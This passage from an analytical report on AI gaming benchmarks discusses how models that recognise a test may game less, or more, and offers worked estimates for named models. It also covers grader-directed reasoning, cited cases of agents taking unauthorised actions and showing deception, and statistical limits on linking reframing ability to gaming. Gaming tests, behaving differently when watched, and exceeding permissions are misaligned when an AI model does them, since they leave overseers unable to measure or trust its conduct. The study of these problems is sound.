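A model may also behave better than usual because a scenario looks like a test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that models can't memorise them from training data, but a model might still infer from an artificial-looking setting that it is being tested.

Suppose a model recognises a test in a share r of its runs and never games in those, and games at a rate g in the rest. The measured rate is then

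measured rate = (1 − r) × g.

If Opus 5.5 recognised the test in 90 percent of its runs, its measured rate of 4.1 percent would correspond to a rate of 41 percent when it did not. For the rate without recognition to be as high as Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8 percent, Opus 5.5 would have to recognise the test in about 93 percent of its runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have to recognise it in nearly 99 percent. Recognition could therefore explain a good part of the gap between models, but Astra would have to recognise the test almost every time for recognition to explain its whole gap.

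Recognition could also raise the rate. A model that takes a scenario for a puzzle may treat finding the loophole as the goal, and some critics read the chess experiments this way. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in July 2026 that capability training makes models reason more about what the grader rewards. Such reasoning might lead a model to exploit a loophole, or to behave well if it expects the grader to penalise cheating. Either way, its behaviour would depend on its beliefs about the grader and might change if it believed there was none.

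A low rate on a test also does not rule out trouble elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have the lowest rates in the tracker, but their agents took unauthorised actions on real systems in 2026, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) and *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Reframing and gaming in the same models

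None of these studies measured reframing ability and gaming in the same models, so they provide no estimate of the correlation that the hypothesis predicts. Sun and colleagues counted correct answers to mathematics problems, and Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani collected ratings of novelty, usefulness and feasibility. Gray Swan's gaming benchmark does not measure reframing.

Simply giving a reframing test to the 20 models in Gray Swan's tracker would be informative only if the relation were strong. With 20 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Several of the models come from the same companies and probably share much of their training, so they amount to fewer than 20 independent cases.

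General capability would be an even larger obstacle, because models that are good at reframing problems will tend to be good at most other things. If reframing scores and capability scores had a correlation of 0.9, capability would account for 81 percent of the variation in reframing, leaving 19 percent for detecting a separate effect. The most capable models are currently among those that game least, so a simple comparison might well show that better reframers game less, even if reframing made gaming more likely.
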